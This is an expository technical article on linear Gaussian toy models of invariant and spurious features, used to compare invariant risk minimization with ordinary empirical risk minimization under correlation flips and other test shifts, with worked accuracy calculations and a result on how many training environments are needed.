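# Linear toy models of invariant and spurious features for testing classifiers out of distribution

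## Spurious cues and the idea of a toy model

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, which usually contain cues that predict the label only under the conditions in which the examples were collected. A linear toy model is a small artificial data source for studying this problem. It consists of a few equations in which some input features keep a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of other features changes from one batch of data to the next. The equations are linear, and usually so are the classifiers, which combine features only through weighted sums. Because researchers write the equations, they know which features a good classifier should use and can check whether a training method has found them.

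The standard illustration is a classifier for cows and camels. Most cows in its training photographs stand in green pasture and most camels in desert, so a neural network can reach a low error by labelling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The example in this form comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which drew on photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image tagger had returned "cow" with 99% confidence for cows in an Alpine pasture, but its top five tags for both beach pictures did not include "cow". Beery and colleagues also measured the effect on fixed wildlife cameras. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of animal images from camera locations it had seen in training and 41% from new locations.

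Adding a few pictures of cows on beaches to the training set does not necessarily fix the problem. Lopez-Paz (2026) suggests in *Against All Likelihood* that networks quickly learn the simple color rule that fits most examples, then memorize the exceptions one by one. The training error would then reach zero, but the network would still apply the color rule to new pictures.

Current systems still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto scenes that ranged from closely related to unrelated. The accuracy of 35 vision models fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the two extremes. When the object was removed, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 questions about real images with a misleading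 cue, and every model scored below chance. They had selected the questions from the errors of GPT-4o, one of the 15 models, so the absolute scores overstate the problem.

### Environments and interventions

An environment is one data source with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as the photographs from one country. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two environments, with 80% of cows on green pasture in the first and 90% in the second. Green predicts "cow" strongly in both, but the difference in strength is the evidence that green is not part of what makes an animal a cow. The usual practice of pooling and shuffling the data destroys this evidence.

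A structural causal model describes where such differences come from. It is a list of equations, each of which produces one variable from others plus random noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use this one:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0,v)$ is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$. The input $X_1$ is a cause of the target $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The task is to predict $Y$ from both inputs. (The target is a number rather than a class, which keeps the arithmetic short; the same definitions apply to classification.)

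An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, which creates a new environment. Changing $\sigma^2$ is an intervention, and so is setting $X_2$ to a constant. No predictor could work under arbitrary changes to the equation for $Y$, so Arjovsky and colleagues allow only interventions that create no causal loops, leave the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged, and keep the variance of $Y$ around that value within a finite range.

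An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label changes. In the example, the best least-squares prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ for every value of $\sigma^2$. The best prediction from both inputs gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, so the weight on $X_2$ is 10/11 when $\sigma^2 = 10$ but only 1/11 when $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. $X_1$ is therefore invariant and $X_2$ is spurious. But the link between $X_2$ and $Y$ is not a coincidence, which is why Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, write "environmental" instead of "spurious".

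### Worst-case risk and average risk

The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$, where $\ell$ is a measure of error such as the squared difference. The goal in this literature is to make the largest risk as small as possible:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every allowed environment, including those with no training data. It may include a correlation flip, a test condition in which a spurious feature predicts the opposite label from the one it predicted in training.

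Ordinary training has a different target. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) minimizes the average loss over the pooled data from the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$:

$$\min_f \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(f)$$

The two goals lead to different predictors in the example. With equal amounts of data from two training environments, $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, least squares on the pooled data puts a weight of 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on $X_2$. The mean squared error of this predictor is about 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, while prediction from $X_1$ alone has errors of 10 and 20. Ignoring $X_2$ is therefore much worse by average training risk. But in a new environment with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the pooled predictor has an error of 0.88 and the $X_1$ rule an error of 0.1. If an intervention sets $X_2$ to a constant, the error of the pooled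 predictor grows without limit as the size of that constant increases. Only the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has a finite worst-case risk.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on what new data the user expects. A user who is confident that new data will resemble the training data should keep $X_2$.

Minimizing the largest risk over the *training* environments does not solve the problem either. In the example, it raises the weight on $X_2$ to 20/21 because the noisier environment has the largest risk. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under regularity conditions, such a predictor is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, so it has the same weakness as ERM.

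*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) restates a 2018 result by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues that a predictor built on all the direct causes of $Y$ minimizes the worst-case squared error when the noise is additive and the mechanism behind $Y$ stays the same. If some of those causes are missing from the data, the relation between $Y$ and the remaining ones can change between environments, and the guarantee no longer holds.

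### From invariant causal prediction to IRM

The idea of using several environments to find stable relations came to machine learning from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, observed that the distribution of a target given all its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs any variable except the target. Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses this invariance to find the causes. It tests, for each subset of the input variables, whether one regression with one distribution of errors fits every environment, then keeps only the variables that all the accepted subsets share. With a probability that the user sets in advance, every variable it returns is a true cause. The method is conservative and may return few variables or none.

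The method also needs inputs that are meaningful variables, which pixels are not. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable. In the example above, the method rejects even the correct answer, because the leftover error of the $X_1$ rule has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with a learned representation, and the test on whole error distributions with a weaker requirement on the best classifier. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the constrained problem

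$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } w' \text{ and every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

The representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, $w$ is the classifier that acts on those features, $w \circ \Phi$ is the two in sequence, and $w'$ is any rival classifier. The constraint means that no other classifier on the same features has lower risk in any single environment. In the example, a representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies the constraint, since the best weight is 1 in both environments. One that keeps both inputs violates it, since the best weight on $X_2$ is 10/11 in one environment and 20/21 in the other. A representation that discards everything also satisfies the constraint, but its higher sum of risks rules it out.

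This problem is hard to solve, because every constraint contains an optimization of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, turns the constraints into a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Now $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy classifier fixed at the number 1.0. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ would change if one scaled all predictions slightly up or down. For the usual convex losses, a gradient of zero means that no rescaling would lower the risk in that environment. The penalty has weight $\lambda \geq 0$, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

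The pooled predictor from the example has a gradient of about +0.59 where $\sigma^2 = 10$ and −0.59 where $\sigma^2 = 20$. The two cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM settles there. Their squares do not cancel, and this is what the penalty picks up. More generally, write a predictor as $b_1 X_1 + b_2 X_2$ and let $s = b_1 + b_2$. Half its gradient is

$$\sigma^2 \left[ s(s-1) + b_2(b_2-1) \right] + b_2^2$$

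An expression of this form can be zero at two different values of $\sigma^2$ only if both the bracket and the last term are zero. So $b_2 = 0$, and $b_1$ must be 0 or 1. Of these, $b_1 = 1$ has the lower risk, so two environments are enough to identify the invariant rule. The penalty weight $\lambda$ must be large, though, because below about 41 the pooled predictor still has a lower IRMv1 objective than the invariant rule.

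IRMv1 is a different problem from IRM. Its penalty is non-convex, so the result of training can depend on the starting point. It also checks invariance with a dummy number instead of a free choice of classifier, which is a weaker check. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) proved in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that every predictor that is invariant in the full sense passes the weaker check, but some predictors that depend on spurious features can too.

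Both versions also need the spurious relationship to differ between environments. If $\sigma^2 = 10$ in both training environments, the weight on $X_2$ would be 10/11 in both, and $X_2$ would appear invariant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, builds its training sets with different cue strengths for this reason.

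### What artificial data can settle

Results on real data have been hard to interpret. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, write that invariant methods have helped in some cases and not in others. Lopez-Paz, one of the four inventors of IRM, now writes that the evidence for its superiority over ERM "was limited". When IRM fails on photographs, a benchmark score does not show whether the objective was wrong, the optimizer stopped at a poor solution, there was too little data, or the environments were too alike.

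The designer of a synthetic model knows which features a predictor should ignore and can measure directly how much weight the predictor gives them. For example, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, shuffle the spurious features at test time, so that any predictor that depends on them loses accuracy. A theorist can also assume unlimited data. Rosenfeld and colleagues do so in a model with normally distributed features, to study the objective apart from the effects of small samples. They compare each method with the optimal invariant predictor, the best classifier that uses the invariant features alone. An experimenter can also change one factor, such as the number of environments, and hold everything else fixed.

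Toy models are better for refuting claims than for supporting them. A claim that a method always finds the invariant predictor is false if the method fails in even one simple model that meets the claim's assumptions. Kamath and colleagues used a model with two binary inputs as such a counterexample for the linear form of IRM, though it doesn't show how often the same failure occurs in practice. A method's success in a toy model is weaker evidence. IRM solves the three-equation example above, but there the two features arrive in separate columns and every relation is linear, neither of which is true of a photograph.

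There are four kinds of evidence on these methods. A proof covers every model that satisfies its assumptions, though real data may not satisfy them. An exact calculation gives the answer for one fully specified model without sampling noise, as with the weights of 1/16 and 15/16 above. Simulations add finite samples and a real optimizer, so they show what training reaches in practice, but their results can depend on how the experimenter tuned each method. Tests on images and text are closest to actual use, but the equations that generate the data are unknown, and deciding which features are invariant and which are spurious is partly a judgment.

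## How the linear Gaussian models and their test shifts are built

The classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues is a useful starting point because the best classifier and its accuracy after a shift both have short formulas.

### The Gaussian model

Each example comes from three steps:

1. Draw a label $y$, which is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise.
2. Draw the invariant features $z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I)$ and the spurious features $z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I)$. The identity matrix $I$ means that the coordinates vary independently around their means.
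3. Mix the two groups into the input $x = S(z_c, z_e)$, where $S$ is an invertible matrix.

$\eta$, $\mu_c$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $S$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ differ. The learner sees the input, the label and the environment of each example, but never $z_c$ and $z_e$ separately. Rosenfeld and colleagues also study nonlinear mixing and require only that the mixing loses no information about the features. They give the two classes opposite means to keep the algebra short, but their proofs do not depend on that choice.

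The best weights follow from Bayes' rule. For a single feature $z$ with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the log of the ratio between its densities under the two labels is

$$\log\frac{p(z \mid y=+1)}{p(z \mid y=-1)} = \frac{(z+\mu)^2 - (z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2\mu z}{\sigma^2}$$

Given the label, the features are independent, so their log-ratios add up. Adding the log-odds of the label itself gives

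$$\log\frac{p(y=+1 \mid z_c, z_e)}{p(y=-1 \mid z_c, z_e)} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \frac{2\mu_c^\top z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{2\mu_e^\top z_e}{\sigma_e^2}$$

The most accurate classifier for this environment predicts $+1$ when the sum is positive. Logistic regression models the log-odds as a weighted sum of this form, so with unlimited data from one environment, ERM finds exactly these weights.

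The optimal invariant predictor leaves out the last term. Its weights are $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$ and its constant is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, neither of which depends on the environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues require it to use all the invariant features, which rules out a classifier that ignores its input.

### A worked example

A simple example has one invariant feature $z_c$ and one spurious feature $z_e$, with balanced labels, unit variances, no mixing, $\mu_c = 1$, and $\mu_e = 2$ in training. The constant term is then zero, so ERM learns the score $2z_c + 4z_e$, and the optimal invariant predictor is $2z_c$.

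When $y = +1$, the ERM score has mean $2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2 = 10$ and variance $2^2 + 4^2 = 20$. The prediction is correct if the score is positive. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $t$. The accuracy is $F(10/\sqrt{20}) = F(2.24)$, or 98.7%, and by symmetry it is the same when $y = -1$. The invariant predictor's score has mean 2 and variance 4, so its accuracy is $F(1)$, or 84.1%. Using $z_e$ therefore raises accuracy by 14.6 percentage points as long as the environment stays the same.

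Now suppose that a correlation flip changes $\mu_e$ to $-2$. The mean of the ERM score falls to $2 - 8 = -6$ and its variance is still 20, so the accuracy is $F(-6/\sqrt{20}) = F(-1.34)$, or 9.0%. Shuffling $z_e$ across the test examples has a milder effect. Half the examples receive a value from their own class and half from the opposite class, so the accuracy is the average of 98.7% and 9.0%, or 53.9%. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

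| Test condition | Mean ERM score when $y=+1$ | ERM accuracy | Invariant predictor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training ($\mu_e = 2$) | 10 | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Weaker link ($\mu_e = 1$) | 6 | 91.0% | 84.1% |
| No link ($\mu_e = 0$) | 2 | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| $z_e$ shuffled | 10 or −6 | 53.9% | 84.1% |
| Correlation flip ($\mu_e = -2$) | −6 | 9.0% | 84.1% |
| Weaker invariant feature ($\mu_c = 0.5$, $\mu_e = 2$) | 9 | 97.8% | 69.1% |

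ERM performs better for any $\mu_e$ above about 0.62, so the spurious feature can lose more than two thirds of its strength before ignoring it becomes the better choice. The ranking in the last row depends on the spurious feature still being reliable while the invariant one has weakened.

All the training data in this example have $\mu_e = 2$, so no method could use them to tell which feature is unstable. With one training environment at $\mu_e = 1$ and another at $\mu_e = 3$, the best weight on $z_e$ would be 2 in the first and 6 in the second, while the best weight on $z_c$ would be 2 in both.

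### Scrambling

In the worked example, the classifier could solve the problem by ignoring one input column. Scrambling prevents this by multiplying the features by one fixed matrix, usually a random rotation, so that each input coordinate combines invariant and spurious features.

A rotation by 45 degrees shows the effect:

$$x_1 = \frac{z_c + z_e}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{z_e - z_c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

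When $y = +1$, the means of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2.12 and 0.71 in training, but −0.71 and −2.12 after the flip. Both means change, so deleting either input does not leave an invariant feature. The invariant feature can still be recovered from the two inputs together, as $z_c = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The optimal invariant predictor becomes $1.41x_1 - 1.41x_2$, and ERM learns $4.24x_1 + 1.41x_2$. Their accuracies are the same as before.

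Scrambling therefore does not change what a linear classifier can achieve, but it does separate methods that learn combinations of inputs from methods that work on one coordinate at a time. Aubin and colleagues leave invariant causal prediction out of their comparison because it can only select existing variables. Arjovsky and colleagues undo the rotation and inspect the weights to measure how much a predictor trained on scrambled data depends on each group of features.

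The matrix must be the same in every environment, because otherwise the correct weights on $x$ would change between environments and the invariant predictor would not be a single rule. It must also preserve the invariant features. Arjovsky and colleagues assume only that some linear map recovers these features from $x$, while the classification and regression models in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) mainly use an invertible matrix.

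An invariant combination can also arise without deliberate scrambling. In *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025), the correlation between the target $Y$ and a nuisance variable $Z$ changes between environments. One input is $Z$ plus noise, and the other is $Y - Z$ plus noise. Neither input alone has a stable relation to $Y$, but $Z$ cancels in their sum, which equals $Y$ plus noise.

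### Other ways to make a feature spurious

In the Gaussian model, the label produces both groups of features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), which reuses the model with balanced labels, calls this the anticausal setting. Other models differ in what connects the spurious feature to the label, and this affects what can change between environments.

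**Causes and effects.** In the three-equation example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the invariant feature is a cause of the target and the spurious feature is an effect of it. Their simulations enlarge each feature to ten dimensions. The simulations have eight versions, which differ in whether the environment changes the noise in the target or in its effects, whether the inputs are scrambled, and whether a hidden variable influences all the others. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) analyzes two related classification models. In one, the label produces all the features, as in the Gaussian model. In the other, the invariant features cause the label, and the label causes the spurious features.

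The direction of causation does not by itself determine which features are stable. In the Gaussian model's equations, the label $y$ causes the invariant features $z_c$, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that $z_c$ can equally be read as causing $y$. The log-odds of $y$ are linear in $z_c$, so drawing $z_c$ first and then $y$ from it gives the same joint distribution. Data on $z_c$ and $y$ alone therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts.

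This also helps explain why they prefer the word "environmental". They object that recent work uses "spurious" for any feature that correlates with the label without causing it, including features that the label causes. In most of this literature, however, "spurious" implies only that the feature's relation to the label is unstable.

**A multiple of the label.** Zhou and colleagues generate the target from the invariant features and then set the spurious features to $X_{\text{sp}} = \mu^{(e)}Y + \text{noise}$, where the multiplier $\mu^{(e)}$ belongs to the environment. With labels of $\pm1$ and unit noise, this is the same equation as for $z_e$ in the Gaussian model. With a numerical target, it behaves somewhat differently. Take one feature of each kind, all noise variances equal to 1, and write $m$ for the multiplier. The least-squares weights are

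$$\frac{1}{1+m^2} \text{ on } X_{\text{inv}}, \qquad \frac{m}{1+m^2} \text{ on } X_{\text{sp}}$$

In the regression model, changing $m$ from 1 to 2 lowers the weight on the invariant feature from 0.5 to 0.2. A varying weight in a regression that uses every input therefore does not prove that the feature is spurious. In the Gaussian classification model, by contrast, the weight on $z_c$ does not depend on $z_e$. Flipping the sign of $m$ has a similar effect in both models. In the regression model, a predictor fitted at $m = 1$ has a mean squared error of 0.5, which rises to 3.5 at $m = -1$, while the invariant rule has an error of 1 at both values of $m$.

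**A confounder.** A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the target. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated this model, in which $U$ and $Z$ are independent standard normal variables:

$$X_{\text{causal}} = U + \text{noise}, \qquad X_{\text{spur}} = s_e Z + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = 2U + Z + \text{noise}$$

The sign $s_e$ is $+1$ in training and $-1$ at test time. $X_{\text{causal}}$ is a noisy measurement of the cause $U$ and, despite its name, does not cause $Y$ in these equations. ERM's test error was about 18 times its training error, and more training data did not reduce the ratio. For a predictor that adjusted for the confounder, the ratio was 1.06.

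The comparison is uneven because the adjusted predictor received $Z$ and ERM did not. A fairer baseline would use $X_{\text{causal}}$ alone. Fokoué does not report its error, but we can estimate it from the factor of 18. Because the two inputs are independent, if using $X_{\text{spur}}$ lowers the least-squares training error by $g$, reversing its sign raises the error by $4g$. With a training error of $T$, the reported ratio implies $T + 4g = 18T$, so $g = 4.25T$. The baseline would have an error of $T + g$, or about 5 times the ERM training error, in both environments. Ignoring the unstable feature is still much better after the flip, but it increases the training error far more than the 1.06 implies.

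*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* distinguishes three ways the environment can act on a confounder. If only the link from the confounder to the observed feature varies, the rule that produces the label stays the same and IRM's assumptions can hold. The paper's experiments use this case. If the effect of the confounder on the label varies, the assumptions fail. If the environment changes how common each value of the confounder is, the causal rules stay the same, but the best prediction from the observed feature can still change because the confounder is not observable.

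A spurious feature can be worth keeping when a cause of the target is missing from the inputs. In the simulation of *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, the target is $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}$, but the predictor can only use $C_2$ and a proxy $X = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise}$. All the variables on the right are independent and have variance 1. Without any shift, the best prediction from $C_2$ alone has an error of 2, and the best prediction from both inputs, $1.5C_2 + 0.5X$, has an error of 1.5. If the mean of the missing cause $C_1$ moves by $\delta$, the errors become $2 + \delta^2$ and $1.5 + 0.25\delta^2$, so the proxy helps even more. If extra noise of variance $\delta^2$ enters $X$ instead, the first error stays at 2 and the second becomes $1.5 + 0.25\delta^2$, so the proxy hurts once $\delta^2$ exceeds 2. The paper's simulations, which fit both predictors on data that already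 contain shifts, show the same pattern.

A correlation can also come from how examples are selected, as when photographers find most of their cows in pastures. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reproduces this with texts. It defines which combinations of label and cue are typical, and typical examples make up 70% of one training environment and 90% of the other. The test set contains only atypical examples, so sampling alone flips the correlation, without changes to any text.

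### Two meanings of "invariant"

A feature can be called invariant if its distribution given the label, $p(z \mid y)$, is the same in every environment, or if the distribution of the label given the feature, $p(y \mid z)$, is the same in every environment. IRM relies on a weaker form of the second property, which concerns only the expected label given the representation. In the Gaussian model, $z_c$ is invariant in both senses because its joint distribution with the label never changes. When the label proportions or the feature values shift, a feature can have one property without the other.

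If the share of positive labels in the worked example rises from 50% to 90%, the distribution $p(z_c \mid y)$ stays the same, but the constant in the log-odds rises from 0 to 2.20, which moves the best cutoff for $z_c$ from 0 to −1.10. The old predictor is still correct 84.1% of the time, while the best predictor from $z_c$ now reaches 93.0%. A method that uses the same rule in both environments therefore cannot reach the best accuracy in each. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* keeps the classes balanced in every environment to avoid this problem.

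In the opposite case, $z_c$ is drawn first, from any distribution, and $y$ is then set to $+1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-2z_c})$. This is the same $p(y \mid z_c)$ as in the worked example. The invariant predictor is right 73.1% of the time in a test environment that contains only $z_c = \pm 0.5$, and 98.2% of the time in one that contains only $z_c = \pm 2$. The second environment is easier, but the invariant predictor is the best rule in both, and its predicted probabilities are correct.

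The distribution of the invariant features can shift in this way only under a fixed $p(y \mid z)$, because a fixed $p(z \mid y)$ lets it change only through the label proportions. Ahuja and colleagues use the more permissive definition. In their linear regression model, the weights connecting the invariant features to the target are constant, but the distributions of the features and the noise may change between environments. For classification, they proved that no algorithm can guarantee success if the invariant features may take values outside the region covered by the training data.

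The last row of the table fits neither definition. Lowering $\mu_c$ from 1 to 0.5 changes $p(z_c \mid y)$ and halves the correct weight on $z_c$. At $z_c = 1$, the old predictor gives the positive class a probability of 88.1%, but the true probability is 73.1%. Its cutoff at zero is still the best decision rule for $z_c$, so accuracy drops to 69.1% only because the classes overlap more.

A spurious feature can also have a stable $p(y \mid z)$ across the training environments by accident. With balanced labels, the weight on $z_e$ is 4 both when $\mu_e = 2$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 1$ and when $\mu_e = 4$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 2$. If these are the only training environments, IRM's criterion does not exclude the feature, and a classifier that uses it would fail after a flip. With several spurious features, a learner can often combine them to get this property, which is why Rosenfeld and colleagues' guarantee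 for IRM requires more training environments than spurious dimensions.

### Design choices

The designer of a toy model decides how hard the invariant features are to find and how easily a classifier comes to rely on the spurious ones. The number of dimensions affects both. With balanced labels, a group of features supports an accuracy of $F(\lVert\mu\rVert/\sigma)$, where $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is the length of the mean vector. Ten spurious features with a mean of 0.63 each are therefore as informative as the single feature with a mean of 2 in the worked example. A model with many weak spurious features tests whether a method can resist their combined effect.

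The usual simulations are small. Aubin and colleagues use five invariant and five spurious dimensions by default, with 10,000 examples in each of three environments. Zhou and colleagues use four environments and 20 inputs, four of them invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real high-dimensional data to be much less favorable, with far more spurious than invariant dimensions and fewer environments than either. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) adds versions with more than two classes and with a numerical target.

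Variances control how strong a feature is, but its overall scale also matters because it affects how easy the feature is to learn. Multiplying $z_c$ by 0.01 leaves its information unchanged but raises its best weight from 2 to 200. Gradient descent may take a long time to reach such a weight, and penalties on large weights discourage it. Aubin and colleagues shrink the invariant features this way in two of their six test problems, one a scrambled version of the other. A method can therefore fail on these two problems because of its optimizer as well as its objective.

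The effect of label noise depends on whether it enters before or after the spurious feature. In a set of colored digit images, Arjovsky and colleagues flip 25% of the labels and then choose the color according to the resulting label. The shape of the digit then predicts the label 75% of the time, while color predicts it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Color carries information about the flips that shape does not, so the invariant feature is only partially informative. Ahuja and colleagues also study a model where the noise is independent of both groups of features. The invariant features are then fully informative, which means that the spurious ones add nothing to them and the lowest possible error in every environment is the noise rate. The worked example is of the partially informative kind, as the gap between 84.1% and 98.7% shows.

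### Test shifts

A correlation flip is the most dramatic test, since a classifier that depends mainly on spurious features falls below chance. But a classifier can also do well on it by relying on the spurious feature with the opposite sign. In the worked example, the score $2z_c - z_e$ is correct 50% of the time in the training environment and 96.3% of the time after the flip, and it beats the optimal invariant predictor only for this reason. Accuracy well above that of the optimal invariant predictor after a flip therefore suggests that the classifier still relies on spurious features.

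A test that uses a flip of ordinary size can also miss a small dependence on $z_e$. The score $2z_c + 0.1z_e$ is 81.6% accurate at $\mu_e = -2$, close to the ideal 84.1%, but only 15.9% accurate at $\mu_e = -40$. A classifier with any nonzero weight on $z_e$ fails if the shift is large enough, so testers who care about the worst case should use extreme values or inspect the weights directly.

Shuffling $z_e$ detects a predictor's dependence on it, whether positive or negative. It keeps the values of $z_e$ but removes their link to the label and to $z_c$. No predictor can then beat the best one that uses $z_c$ alone, and $2z_c - z_e$ drops to 73.2%. This gives the test a known maximum accuracy, which Aubin and colleagues estimate with an oracle, a model trained on data whose spurious features are also randomized. The designer has to shuffle before scrambling the inputs, and so needs access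 to the underlying features. Shuffling is also harsher than setting $\mu_e$ to zero (ERM scores 53.9% with shuffling and 67.3% with $\mu_e = 0$), because the shuffled values are still large and often point to the wrong class.

Testing on newly drawn environments measures average rather than worst-case performance, and the result depends on the distribution of environments. If $\mu_e$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, ERM in the worked example has an average accuracy of 63.1%, though it still beats the invariant predictor in 27% of environments. If the mean is instead 2, as in the training data, the average is 95.2%. The test is informative about future use only if the assumed distribution of environments is realistic.

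Shifting the invariant features tests whether the supposedly stable part of the predictor still works under new conditions. When $\mu_c$ falls to 0.5, the invariant predictor loses 15 points, while ERM, which relies on the spurious feature, loses less than one. A ranking based on this test alone would therefore favor ERM, even though it fails after a flip. To find out why a method fails, an experimenter has to shift the two groups of features separately.

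## Theory: how many training environments are needed

A combination of spurious features can look invariant across the training environments by chance, so a method may need many environments to rule such combinations out. The environment complexity of a method is the number of training environments it needs to find the optimal invariant predictor, given unlimited data from each. In the Gaussian model, this number depends mainly on the number of spurious dimensions, $d_e$. Below, $d_c$ is the number of invariant dimensions and $E$ is the number of training environments.

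### A spurious combination that looks invariant

The earlier worked example extends to two spurious features. Labels are balanced, all variances are 1, and $\mu_c = 1$. The spurious means are $(2, 1)$ in one training environment and $(1, 2)$ in the other. Neither spurious feature is stable on its own, because the best weights on them are $(4, 2)$ in the first environment and $(2, 4)$ in the second.

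Their sum behaves differently. Along the direction $p = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the combination $p^\top z_e$ has mean $3/\sqrt{2} = 2.12$ and variance 1 in both environments. Its relation to the label is therefore the same in both, and a representation that outputs $z_c$ and $p^\top z_e$ satisfies IRM's constraint. The best classifier on this representation has the score

$$2z_c + 4.24\,p^\top z_e = 2z_c + 3z_{e,1} + 3z_{e,2}$$

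When $y = +1$ this score has mean 11 and variance 22, so its accuracy is $F(11/\sqrt{22}) = F(2.35)$, or 99.0%.

ERM learns the same classifier as IRM here. Exchanging the two spurious features turns one environment into the other, so ERM gives both features the same weight on the pooled data. The resulting classifier has the lowest pooled logistic loss of any linear classifier. It also satisfies IRM's constraint, so it is IRM's optimum too, and knowing which environment each example came from doesn't improve IRM's classifier.

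| Classifier | Both training environments | Correlation flip | New environment, mean $(2,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal invariant predictor, $2z_c$ | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| IRM and ERM, $2z_c + 3z_{e,1} + 3z_{e,2}$ | 99.0% | 6.8% | 85.7% |
| Spurious features only, $3z_{e,1} + 3z_{e,2}$ | 98.3% | 1.7% | 76.0% |

Adding the environment in the last column to the training set solves the problem. The mean of $p^\top z_e$ there is only 0.71, so its best weight is 1.41 instead of 4.24, and the representation no longer satisfies the constraint. No other direction can replace it, because its mean would have to be equal in all three environments:

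$$2p_1 + p_2 = p_1 + 2p_2 = 2p_1 - p_2$$

Only $p = 0$ solves these equations. IRM's optimum is then $2z_c$, even though the old classifier is still slightly more accurate than $2z_c$ in the new environment.

### The threshold for IRM

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved the general result for linear mixing, linear representations and unlimited data. Their Theorem 5.1 has two parts:

- If $E > d_e$, and the environments meet certain non-degeneracy conditions, every representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features.
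- If $E \le d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor. This is true of both the logistic loss and the error rate.

Below the threshold, then, IRM fails even if the optimizer works perfectly.

The proof of the second part constructs a direction like the one in the example. The best weight on $p^\top z_e$ is twice its mean divided by its variance. With $p$ of length 1, this weight is equal in all environments if

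$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is a single number. These are $E$ linear equations in the $d_e$ coordinates of $p$, so they have a solution as long as $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent. The best weight is then $2\tilde\mu$ everywhere. If the variances differ, the distribution of $p^\top z_e$ still changes between environments, but IRM's constraint concerns only the best classifier. The new feature carries information about the label that $z_c$ lacks, so adding it lowers the risk.

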